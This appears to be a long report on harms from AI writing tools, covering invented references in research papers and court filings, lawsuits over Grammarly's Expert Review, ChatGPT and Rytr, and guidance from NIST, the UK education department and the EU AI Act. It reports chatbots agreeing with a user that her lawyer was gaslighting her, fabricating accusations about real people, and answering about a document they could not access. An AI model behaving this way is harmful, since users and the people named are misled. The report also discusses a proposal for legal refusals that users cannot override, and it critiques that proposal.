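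Invented references also credit well-known scholars with papers they never wrote. Many of the names in these references match nobody in the field, but the researchers on arXiv whose names did match had on average 69% more publications than the people credited in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, and this may have a larger effect because there are far more genuine references than invented ones.

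### Papers checked one by one

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) instead identified individual papers with invented references. They examined all 17,842 papers from six language-processing conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Software searched for references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences, and flagged those whose titles did not closely match any database record. The researchers then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first invented one in each paper.

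The researchers counted a reference as invented if they couldn't find the work, or if the nearest match differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. By this standard, 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) contained an invented reference. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software ignored references to journals and books outside the field.

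The hand checks also show why Zhao and colleagues don't accuse anyone. Of the 2,950 papers the software flagged, only 295 contained an invented reference. Checkers confirmed an invention in 59 of the 77 papers with four or more flags, compared with about one in 18 of those with a single flag. But an organiser who checked only papers with four or more flags would have missed 80% of the confirmed cases.

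Even a citation confirmed to be invented doesn't prove that the author used AI. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, with real papers citing it. An author could have copied the citation from there or imported it through reference software, without checking that the paper existed and without using a chatbot.

The two kinds of count can differ widely. In biomedicine, the review reported by CIDRAP found an invented reference in about one in 277 papers in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central implies one invented reference for every seven papers, at an average of about 51 references per paper. Both could be right only if affected papers averaged nearly 40 invented references each, but evidence suggests that most have only a few. The stricter count probably misses many invented references, and the statistical one may include some real works,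 so the true figure may lie between them.

### What moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues also measured how many invented references get past the checks on a paper. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions with the help of software but don't systematically audit reference lists. In August 2025, the estimated rate of invented references was 2.2% in the papers they rejected, several times the rate in the papers they accepted. Still, 78.8% of the invented references got through moderation, because they were in papers that the moderators had no other reason to reject.

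Journals caught even fewer. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure may be somewhat too high if it includes genuine works missing from the databases, which an editor would have no reason to remove. Journals in the top tenth for scientific impact had clearly lower rates and those in the bottom tenth had higher ones, but impact made little difference among the rest.

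If both percentages applied to the same references, about two-thirds would get through both moderation and publication. The figures come from different archives, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a developer can't count on later readers to remove what its tool invents.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote, according to 404 Media. Examples of such evidence include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. CERN Courier (2026) calls this a one-strike rule.

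Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Someone has to check each suspected invention by hand, and most flags are false alarms. Sakai and colleagues had argued against automatic penalties in January, partly because of the contaminated databases. They preferred to give authors a tool to check references before submission and a chance to correct mistakes afterwards. A ban may deter careless authors, but only a check before submission helps someone who copied a false entry in good faith.

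### Court filings

The main source on AI errors in court filings is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. It lists court decisions from around the world in which a party relied on material invented by AI, usually fake cases, but it is not equivalent to an audit of 111 million references, and no such audit exists for courts. The total rose from about 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

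The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, but part of it may come from delays in recording. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held when that year began. Charlotin evidently adds many decisions months late, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise.

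Most of the people in the database represented themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the records on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US cases, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers have less excuse for such errors because checking authorities is part of their job, while people without lawyers may not know how to look up a case and may have no access to a paid legal database.

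These numbers are not error rates, because a case enters the database only if someone notices the problem and a judge writes about it. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, but the number is clearly large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. The Decoder describes a study that found the share of US federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Charlotin himself says that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

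Most of the records also don't identify the product that caused the errors. In 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found the tool listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Only 117 cases had a named tool. About 57 of these involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product made for lawyers, which shows that specialised legal tools can also produce such errors. A developer can't use these figures to compare its tool with a competitor's, because they depend on how many people use each product and how many admit using it.

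### Recent cases, and doubts about whether AI was involved

In November 2026, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, turned out to have cited a non-existent case in the High Court. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes an extract saying the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use an AI writing tool, and a warning inside a chatbot would not have reached someone who was only searching the web.

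Later that month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises several of them. In a dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a real senior judge, which is both an invented citation and a misattribution.

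In another of the cases, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and told it to write a victim personal statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Such a statement is supposed to tell the court, in the person's own words, how a crime affected them. A tool that checks references would have found nothing wrong, because the case involved no citations. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

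Counts for the same country can differ because their compilers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 cases by October, including suspected as well as confirmed ones.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has a similar ambiguity. He normally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but he also includes some decisions in which AI use was "alleged but not confirmed". Judges often infer that AI was used because a cited case doesn't exist. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges dealt with fake citations and other false information in at least 13 cases over about a year, and that not all of the people responsible admitted to using AI.

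Other trackers can be less careful. One database of AI failures, described in a report listed by Newsroom America, included a case in which the lawyer had expressly denied using AI to write the passage and the court had not established that AI was responsible. Lawyers also miscited cases before chatbots existed. AI is the most likely explanation for a completely fictitious case with a plausible name and number, but carelessness is just as likely as AI to explain a wrong page number or a misquoted sentence.

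### How courts respond

Judges have not settled on a standard penalty. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs after finding fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the majority responded to a brief full of errors with a reminder to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* calls the majority's tolerance "astonishing".

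Vaquill found a median of $3,000, including awards of legal fees, across the US cases involving lawyers for which the database gives a dollar figure. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest once someone raised the problem.

Some courts have considered requiring filers to confirm that their documents are accurate. The Fifth Circuit proposed that everyone filing a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) notes that the court decided against the rule. Florida chose a requirement that applies whether or not filers use AI. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), filers there must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This avoids arguments over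 whether AI was involved, but a signed verification doesn't guarantee that anyone looked at the cases.

### Why telling users to check is not enough

Some lawyers still don't check their citations even after being caught, though lawyers should be the users most likely to follow a warning. Lawyers have a professional duty to check, and the consequences of not checking have been widely reported since 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who filed quotations that did not exist, although he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the errors, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Masnick reports on lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

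These are extreme examples, and a database of failures doesn't count the lawyers who check everything. But they suggest that a developer should not treat a line of advice under the text box as its main safeguard, because even a user who knows the risk may skip the check or do only part of it.

Developers can do some of the checking themselves. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, offers software that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. A legal writing tool could run this check before the user sees the draft.

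Such a lookup won't reveal that a later court overturned the case. Hicks explains that finding this out takes a separate kind of database. The writer also still has to read the case. A tool can make this easier by opening the cited passage beside the sentence that relies on it, and by keeping the citation marked as unread until the writer has looked at the passage.

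## Disputes over particular products: Grammarly, ChatGPT and Rytr

When a lawyer cites a case that an AI tool invented, judges usually penalise the lawyer, who could have looked it up. In a smaller group of disputes, the injured party or a regulator has instead pursued the company behind the tool. These disputes depend on what the company could have known when it designed the product and what it should have done about it.

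### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025, Superhuman added a feature called Expert Review to Grammarly. Paying users could submit a draft and get AI-generated feedback "inspired" by well-known people, including the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, the feature also named more obscure academics. Superhuman does not appear to have asked permission from any of the people named, some of whom were dead.

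Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist who founded the news organisation The Markup, learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). She also says that the edits credited to her made sentences "worse, more complex", according to LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). Bad advice under an editor's name can damage the editor's reputation, and users may trust it more because of the name.

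Superhuman first defended the feature by saying that it referred to these experts "because their published works are publicly available" and only for educational purposes, according to The Human2AI's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). This defence confuses quoting a passage from one of King's books, which anyone can do if they name him as the source, with attaching his name to new comments that a model wrote about a stranger's draft, as Expert Review did. The word "inspired" might tell a careful user that King didn't write the comments, but it doesn't replace his consent.

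Writers objected publicly. In *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, Ryan (2026) complained that such companies leave it to "the people harmed" to stop them. On 11 March 2026, Angwin filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York. The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* reports that Superhuman withdrew the feature around the same time and admitted that it "fell short".

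Angwin is the only named plaintiff, but the suit claims more than $5 million in damages for everyone affected, according to a Wired report quoted in FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026). A judge would have to approve the class before the suit could cover anyone else. Superhuman has withdrawn the feature but may still owe damages for the roughly seven months it was available.

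A design review could have found this fault without testing, because Expert Review credited people with words they had not written every time it worked as intended. Invented references, by contrast, are occasional failures. Superhuman could have offered the same comments under plain labels, such as "clarity" or "structure", or paid experts who agreed to the use of their names.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

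On 4 March 2026, the Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. The ChatGPT user in this dispute was the insurer's opponent in court.

Nippon Life (2026) gives the following account in its complaint. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer over disability benefits. In January 2024 she settled, gave up any further claims and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the case again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he explained why she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. She then filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements.

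In February 2025, the judge refused to reopen the case and wrote that the plaintiff's "second thoughts" were not a valid reason to do so. The plaintiff had just started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. She filed 44 motions and similar documents in that lawsuit. The insurer also lists 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof, one of which is among the 44. It alleges that ChatGPT helped her prepare all of these. According to Zeller, in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the insurer wants about $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

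One of the 44 filings cited "Carr v. Gateway" as a 2013 decision in which a federal court in South Carolina refused to send a dispute to arbitration. Nippon Life found no case with that title and citation. The volume and page numbers led to two unrelated cases, one about overtime pay and the other about a missed promotion. When someone asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with the case, it produced a summary with the same year, volume and page. A user who checks a citation by asking the chatbot may therefore get the same error with more detail.

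A lookup in a legal database would probably have caught this citation, but it would not have stopped Dela Torre from repeatedly asking courts to revive claims she had given up, which was the larger problem.

The insurer alleges that OpenAI practised law without a licence, induced Dela Torre to break the settlement and helped her to abuse the court process. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that Illinois has a 1917 law banning corporations from providing legal services, which seems to fit OpenAI well. Nippon Life instead based its first claim on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. OpenAI could therefore defeat this claim without the court deciding whether a company may give legal advice through a chatbot.

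### The user's responsibility and the product's design

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It called ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to justice, and noted that users agree not to rely on it in place of professional advice. OpenAI also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, and that the judges in her cases could decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

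The facts partly support this argument. Dela Torre had correct advice from a qualified lawyer before she turned to ChatGPT, and she continued after a judge had ruled that the settlement was valid. The argument is weaker when applied to how the dispute began. She asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's letter, and its answer turned her against correct advice. Developers know that models tend to agree with their users, so they can expect some users who seek support against a lawyer, doctor or teacher to get this kind of answer.

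Kalish accuses OpenAI of taking incompatible positions by praising ChatGPT's usefulness in legal work while describing it as a program that merely predicts words. The two descriptions can both be true, since a legal textbook is useful even though it cannot understand the law, but the textbook's publisher still decides what goes into it. Nippon Life similarly argues in its reply that product liability law makes OpenAI responsible for its tool.

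The insurer also has to connect OpenAI with this settlement. It alleges that OpenAI monitors conversations and therefore knew of Dela Torre's chats. It has also cited OpenAI's report on a separate incident in which AI agents hacked another company. In that report, OpenAI described a model as "knowing" certain facts. The wording is awkward for OpenAI, but it is not evidence that anyone there knew about the Illinois disability settlement.

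*Designed to Cross*, an essay on Stanford Law School's website, argues that the ChatGPT case should be about a defective product, which avoids the question of what ChatGPT knows. On this approach, a design is defective if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by choosing a reasonable alternative. The essay separates general legal information from conclusions about one person's legal position, and argues that a chatbot should be designed to refuse to give such conclusions, with no way for users to override the refusal. It also calls for records of how the system reached its legal answers, and for notices about information the system lacks, such as a local court's rules. Under the essay's approach, a disclaimer would not excuse a product that is unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use.

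This approach would give developers a standard they could test before release, instead of leaving courts to judge one conversation at a time. But the proposed refusals might have prevented the most useful answer. By Nippon Life's account, the letter Dela Torre uploaded explained that the court had dismissed her case with prejudice. ChatGPT could have explained what that meant, pointed out that her lawyer's advice was consistent with it and suggested that she ask another lawyer before firing the first. All of this would have been advice about her own legal position, so a strict refusal would have blocked it along with the harmful answer. People who use chatbots because they can't afford a lawyer would lose this kind of help.

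The essay and the complaint also give different dates for OpenAI's ban on relying on ChatGPT for legal advice. The essay dates it to October 2024 and treats it as proof that the company knew of the risk before the harm occurred. The complaint dates it to 29 October 2025, months after Dela Torre first used ChatGPT to reopen her case. If the complaint is right, the ban is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand. The New York case of 2023 is better evidence for the insurer, because it had already made ChatGPT's invented citations widely known.

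The use was also foreseeable. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. In a design review, OpenAI could have tested what the chatbot does when such a user uploads a settlement, a dismissal or a lawyer's refusal. More seriously, Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged so that the company could collect their data. Only OpenAI's internal records are likely to settle that, and the insurer would probably get them only if the case goes ahead.

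The case was still pending in October 2026, without a decision on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

### False statements about real people

Nippon Life objects to what a user did with ChatGPT's text, whereas Mark Walters objected to the text itself, in a defamation case that Goldman (2025) describes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a group with which both men were associated. The summary falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious and established within 90 minutes that the claim was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

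OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, argued that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and went to great effort to warn users that they could still occur. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had admitted suffering no actual damage.

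Warnings counted heavily in the first two. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the judge's finding that Riehl had received repeated disclaimers about mistaken output. ChatGPT had also displayed more specific notices that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. On fault, the judge gave OpenAI credit for warning users and trying to reduce errors. Walters had argued that releasing a product known to hallucinate was negligent. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been.

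The judge gave warnings more weight than the experiments with writers would justify. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about a biased assistant did not reduce its influence. But the judge had to decide what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have believed, not how well warnings work in general. Riehl already knew that ChatGPT made things up. A first-time user who saw only the usual disclaimer under the text box might have more reason to believe the output.

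Goldman also says that there is little point in suing over a chatbot's false statements if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, and that a court that measures care by industry practice favours OpenAI, because a company of that size largely sets the practice. Walters also made the defence easier by not challenging OpenAI's expert.

ChatGPT produced a summary of the document even though its output included specific notices that it had no access to it. A design review could have caught this fault. If the output had ended with the notice, it would not have contained the accusation that led to the lawsuit.

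In a later case, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over its Bard chatbot, a predecessor of Gemini. He alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution (Claims Journal, 2026). On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

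This does not contradict the Georgia ruling, because the Georgia judge had evidence about what Riehl believed and what OpenAI had done, while the Delaware judge was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead. She did not rule out Starbuck's claim that Google had deliberately biased the model against him, though he said he had learned this from the chatbot. A chatbot's account of its own programming is very weak evidence, since it may be another hallucination. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, but he dropped that case.

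A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, may have a stronger claim than either man because it can point to lost business. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers who cancelled contracts said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit, but the AI summary above Google's search results said there had. Wolf River sued in March 2025 and wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to the state courts.

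Wolf River also alleges that the sources cited in the summary did not support the accusation. If so, this was an unusually harmful citation error, and software that compared the accusation with the cited pages might have caught it. A developer could reserve its strictest check for statements that accuse a named person or company of wrongdoing, and omit any that no source contains.

In 2026, the Munich court that ruled on song lyrics issued a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI summaries, and held that such text has no free-speech protection, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Google said it would appeal and that the "overwhelming majority" of its summaries were accurate. High average accuracy is little help to a business that is falsely described, particularly if the same false summary appears whenever a customer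 searches for its name.

### Rytr and the review generator

Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing tool with an option for generating customer reviews. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that this option produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC argued that people would probably use the reviews to deceive shoppers. Honest businesses could also lose customers to competitors with fake reviews.

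The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive and of engaging in an unfair practice. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* notes that Rytr settled without admitting liability. In December 2024, the FTC banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Two of the agency's commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the same reasoning would also apply to the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use any of these to write a false advertisement. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the ban with Rytr's consent.

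The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a political reason and a legal one for dropping its order against Rytr. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC also concluded that its original complaint had not described a violation of the law, because it had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew or should have known of such use. The tool also had a legitimate use, writing first drafts that real customers could edit. The legal reasoning closely follows the 2024 dissents, so the agency did not devise it to fit the Action Plan.

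The original case identified no fake reviews, which is a serious gap. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil adds nothing to what the writer knows, while a model asked for a detailed product review has to make up whatever the customer leaves out. If a customer types only "good blender, quiet", any sentence about how the blender crushes ice is invented, even if the customer is real and honest.

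A design review could have dealt with both problems. The tool could have asked customers what they had bought and what happened when they used it, then limited the draft to their answers. Rytr could also have capped the number of reviews per account, since no genuine customer needs thousands in a month. Its own usage records would have shown which accounts to look at.

Those records may still matter legally. The FTC accepts that a supplier can break the law if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use its product to deceive. A company with clear evidence that a client was posting fake reviews could not rely on the outcome of the Rytr case. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the agency objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

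### How harms become cases

Once a single well-documented case has shown that a harm is possible, the next developer of a similar product can hardly call it unforeseeable. This is true even if the company wins in court. Walters lost his case against OpenAI, but nobody disputed that ChatGPT had produced a false accusation about him. A complaint that no court has tested is weaker evidence, and much of what is publicly known about Dela Torre's conversations with ChatGPT comes from the company suing OpenAI.

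Lawsuits cannot show how often a harm happens, because most victims never sue and many never find out. Angwin learned about Expert Review from another journalist, and Wolf River discovered the false summary only after asking customers why they had cancelled. A scholar whose name appears on an invented paper is less likely to hear about it and has less reason to hire a lawyer. The people who do sue tend to be well known or to have lost a lot of money, so common but small harms can be almost absent from the courts. Dela Torre's dozens of filings came from a single user. To estimate how many others get similar advice, OpenAI would have to test ChatGPT with many such letters or study a sample of real conversations.

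## What official guidance and law ask of developers

Lawsuits come only after harm has happened, but governments have also told developers what to do beforehand. Much of this guidance is voluntary, but it covers more of the four concerns than the law does. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act may require a developer to mark an essay as machine-made, but it doesn't require the developer to check that the works cited in the essay exist.

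### NIST's advice on generative AI

The most detailed US guidance is voluntary and comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The Generative AI Profile, a volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes twelve risks and suggests actions for each.

Three of the twelve risks NIST lists cover most of the problems in this report. "Confabulation" is NIST's word for hallucination, and its description mentions made-up citations that appear to justify an answer. "Human-AI configuration" includes over-reliance and the opposite mistake of avoiding a useful tool. NIST expects over-reliance to grow as the technology becomes more reliable, and warns that over-reliance can make confabulation more harmful. "Intellectual property" includes plagiarism and the reproduction of memorised text.

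NIST's list does not include misattribution. Its closest remark is that lawyers are debating the use of a person's identity, likeness or voice without permission. NIST made that remark in July 2024, about a year before Superhuman put real people's names on AI-written comments in Grammarly.

NIST suggests that developers "review and verify sources and citations" both before release and while the product is in use. One of its suggestions for over-reliance is to "verify adequacy of GAI system user instructions through user testing". Such testing might show that the usual warning about possible mistakes changes very little, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues found with their warnings about bias. For copied text, NIST recommends deliberately trying to make the model output its training data. It also tells companies to re-evaluate third-party models after customising them, which is good advice given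 that further training led GPT-4o to reproduce long passages from books.

NIST does not say how many citations to check or how many errors are too many. Each organisation sets its own "risk tolerance". The number matters, because a small test can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a tool invents 1% of its references. The chance that a sample of 50 contains no invented reference is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so a developer who checks 50 will more often than not find nothing wrong. It would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A developer could also follow the advice by looking up titles alone, which would miss unsupported citations.

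The future of this guidance is uncertain. NIST wrote the profile under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In mid-2026, NIST still listed the profile on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page but said it was revising the main framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), President Trump's AI Action Plan calls for a revision that removes references to misinformation and diversity. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the main framework for public comment, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI stands for super intelligence). Advice on false citations could survive the removal of references to misinformation because it concerns whether a product works, but the 2024 profile describes confabulation as a source of misinformation.

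### Thinking of harms during design

NIST also suggests that developers plan for "foreseeable misuse, abuse, and off-label use". To do that, a team needs a way to anticipate that misuse. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues built a tool for this (*Farsight*, 2024), intended for people prototyping an AI application by writing prompts.

When a developer writes a prompt, Farsight compares it with reports of past AI failures and shows an alert that depends on how closely they match. A side panel lists the most relevant news reports alongside possible uses of the application suggested by a language model, including high-stakes uses and misuse. For each use, the model then suggests who might be affected, including people who don't use the application, and how each of them might be harmed. The results appear in a branching diagram that the developer can edit, extend and prune.

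The method's third step would probably have exposed the fault in Expert Review. A team that had to list the people, other than users, whom a feature affects could hardly have left out those whose names were on the comments. For a button that adds sources to a draft, the same step would lead the team to list the judge who receives the brief and the scholar credited with a paper she never wrote.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people who build AI prototypes. After using it, participants were better at identifying a prompt's possible harms on their own, and they found it more useful and usable than existing resources. Their comments suggest that it also led them to think more about end users and less immediate harms. The experiment measured how well participants could identify harms but didn't track what they went on to build, so it isn't evidence that their products did less harm.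 Farsight also uses a language model to suggest harms, and a hurried team might over-rely on it by accepting its list and looking no further.

### Standards for products sold to schools

The UK Department for Education first published *Generative AI* (2025), its safety standards for AI products in English schools and colleges, in January 2025. The version of 19 January 2026 is much more demanding. The standards are guidance, but schools can use them to decide what to buy, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to follow them. A supplier is also responsible for standards that only a company further up the supply chain can meet, so a product developer can't excuse a fault by attributing it to the underlying model.

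The *Generative AI* standards cover over-reliance in more detail than the other official documents. Products should start with hints or partial steps, ask pupils what they already understand, and "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt". Products should also detect "cognitive offloading", where a pupil gets the system to do the work, and report to teachers how often pupils ask for this and how much of it the product provides. Signs of offloading include pasting text into an answer box and accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills most of the answer. Accepting the 24-word suggestions in the experiments on opinions might well count as offloading.

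Software can easily log these signs, but they can mislead. A pupil who pastes in a paragraph may have written it herself in another program, and one who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves none of these signs.

The standards are weak on writing tools. The department recognises "research and writing aids" as a type of product but does not list them among the types covered by the section on cognitive development. That list is not exhaustive, so the section may still apply. Elsewhere in the section, the department treats writing aids as a mode in which full solutions "may be more readily available", and asks for some friction or a teacher's approval before a pupil can switch to it from a tutoring mode. This safeguard would not apply where a school buys only a writing aid, because there would be no tutoring mode to switch from.

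The guidance on emotional dependence covers writing aids. Developers should keep phrases such as "I think" out of their products' responses, limit how long pupils can use a product and alert staff to worrying patterns of use. Avoiding such phrases may also reduce over-reliance, since humanlike phrasing encourages it. A tool would presumably have to replace a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." with something like "No record of this article was found", which is more useful.

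The department says less about the other concerns. It expects products not to flatter users or show "unjustified confidence", which arguably covers invented references, but it sets no test for the accuracy of references. It mentions plagiarism checks only as something a writing aid could provide. Its section on intellectual property deals with protecting pupils' and teachers' work from being used to train models and doesn't address copied passages in the tool's output.

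The new standards describe product features, and the experiments with writers give only limited evidence that such features protect learning. In the *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister therefore overstated their effect by saying that they "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". Davies (2026), whose organisation gathered students' views for the government, suspects in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools now in schools don't yet meet the standards.

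The US Department of Education also published a guide, *Designing for Education with Artificial Intelligence*, in July 2024, which is broader and less specific. The risks it lists include misinformation, with hallucinations as an example, and underprepared users, which is the closest it comes to over-reliance. The guide was never binding, and in March 2025 the department laid off the staff of the office that produced it. Developers can still take ideas from it, but it is a poor indication of what the department expects today.

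### Marking and disclosure under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act is binding, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A "provider" in the Act is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, so the term can cover a product developer as well as a model developer. A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses a system for more than personal purposes.

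| Duty | Who has it | In force from | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 | It is obvious |
| Mark generated text so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Standard editing; no substantial change to the user's text or its meaning |
| Disclose that published text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Human review or editorial control, with someone responsible for publication |

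The December date comes from amendments that EU lawmakers made in 2026 to give older systems more time. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish report from the day the period ended, confirms that the marking duty covers text as well as images, audio and video.

The three duties deal with where text comes from, so they mainly address one kind of misattribution, in which someone presents AI text as human writing. None of them concerns accuracy, plagiarism from earlier authors or over-reliance.

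The editing exception is important for writing tools because people use them more often to change their own text than to write from scratch. It clearly covers a grammar checker that corrects commas, but not a chatbot that writes an essay from a one-line request. It is harder to say whether it covers a tool that halves the length of a report or makes a complaint sound more forceful, since either change can alter the meaning.

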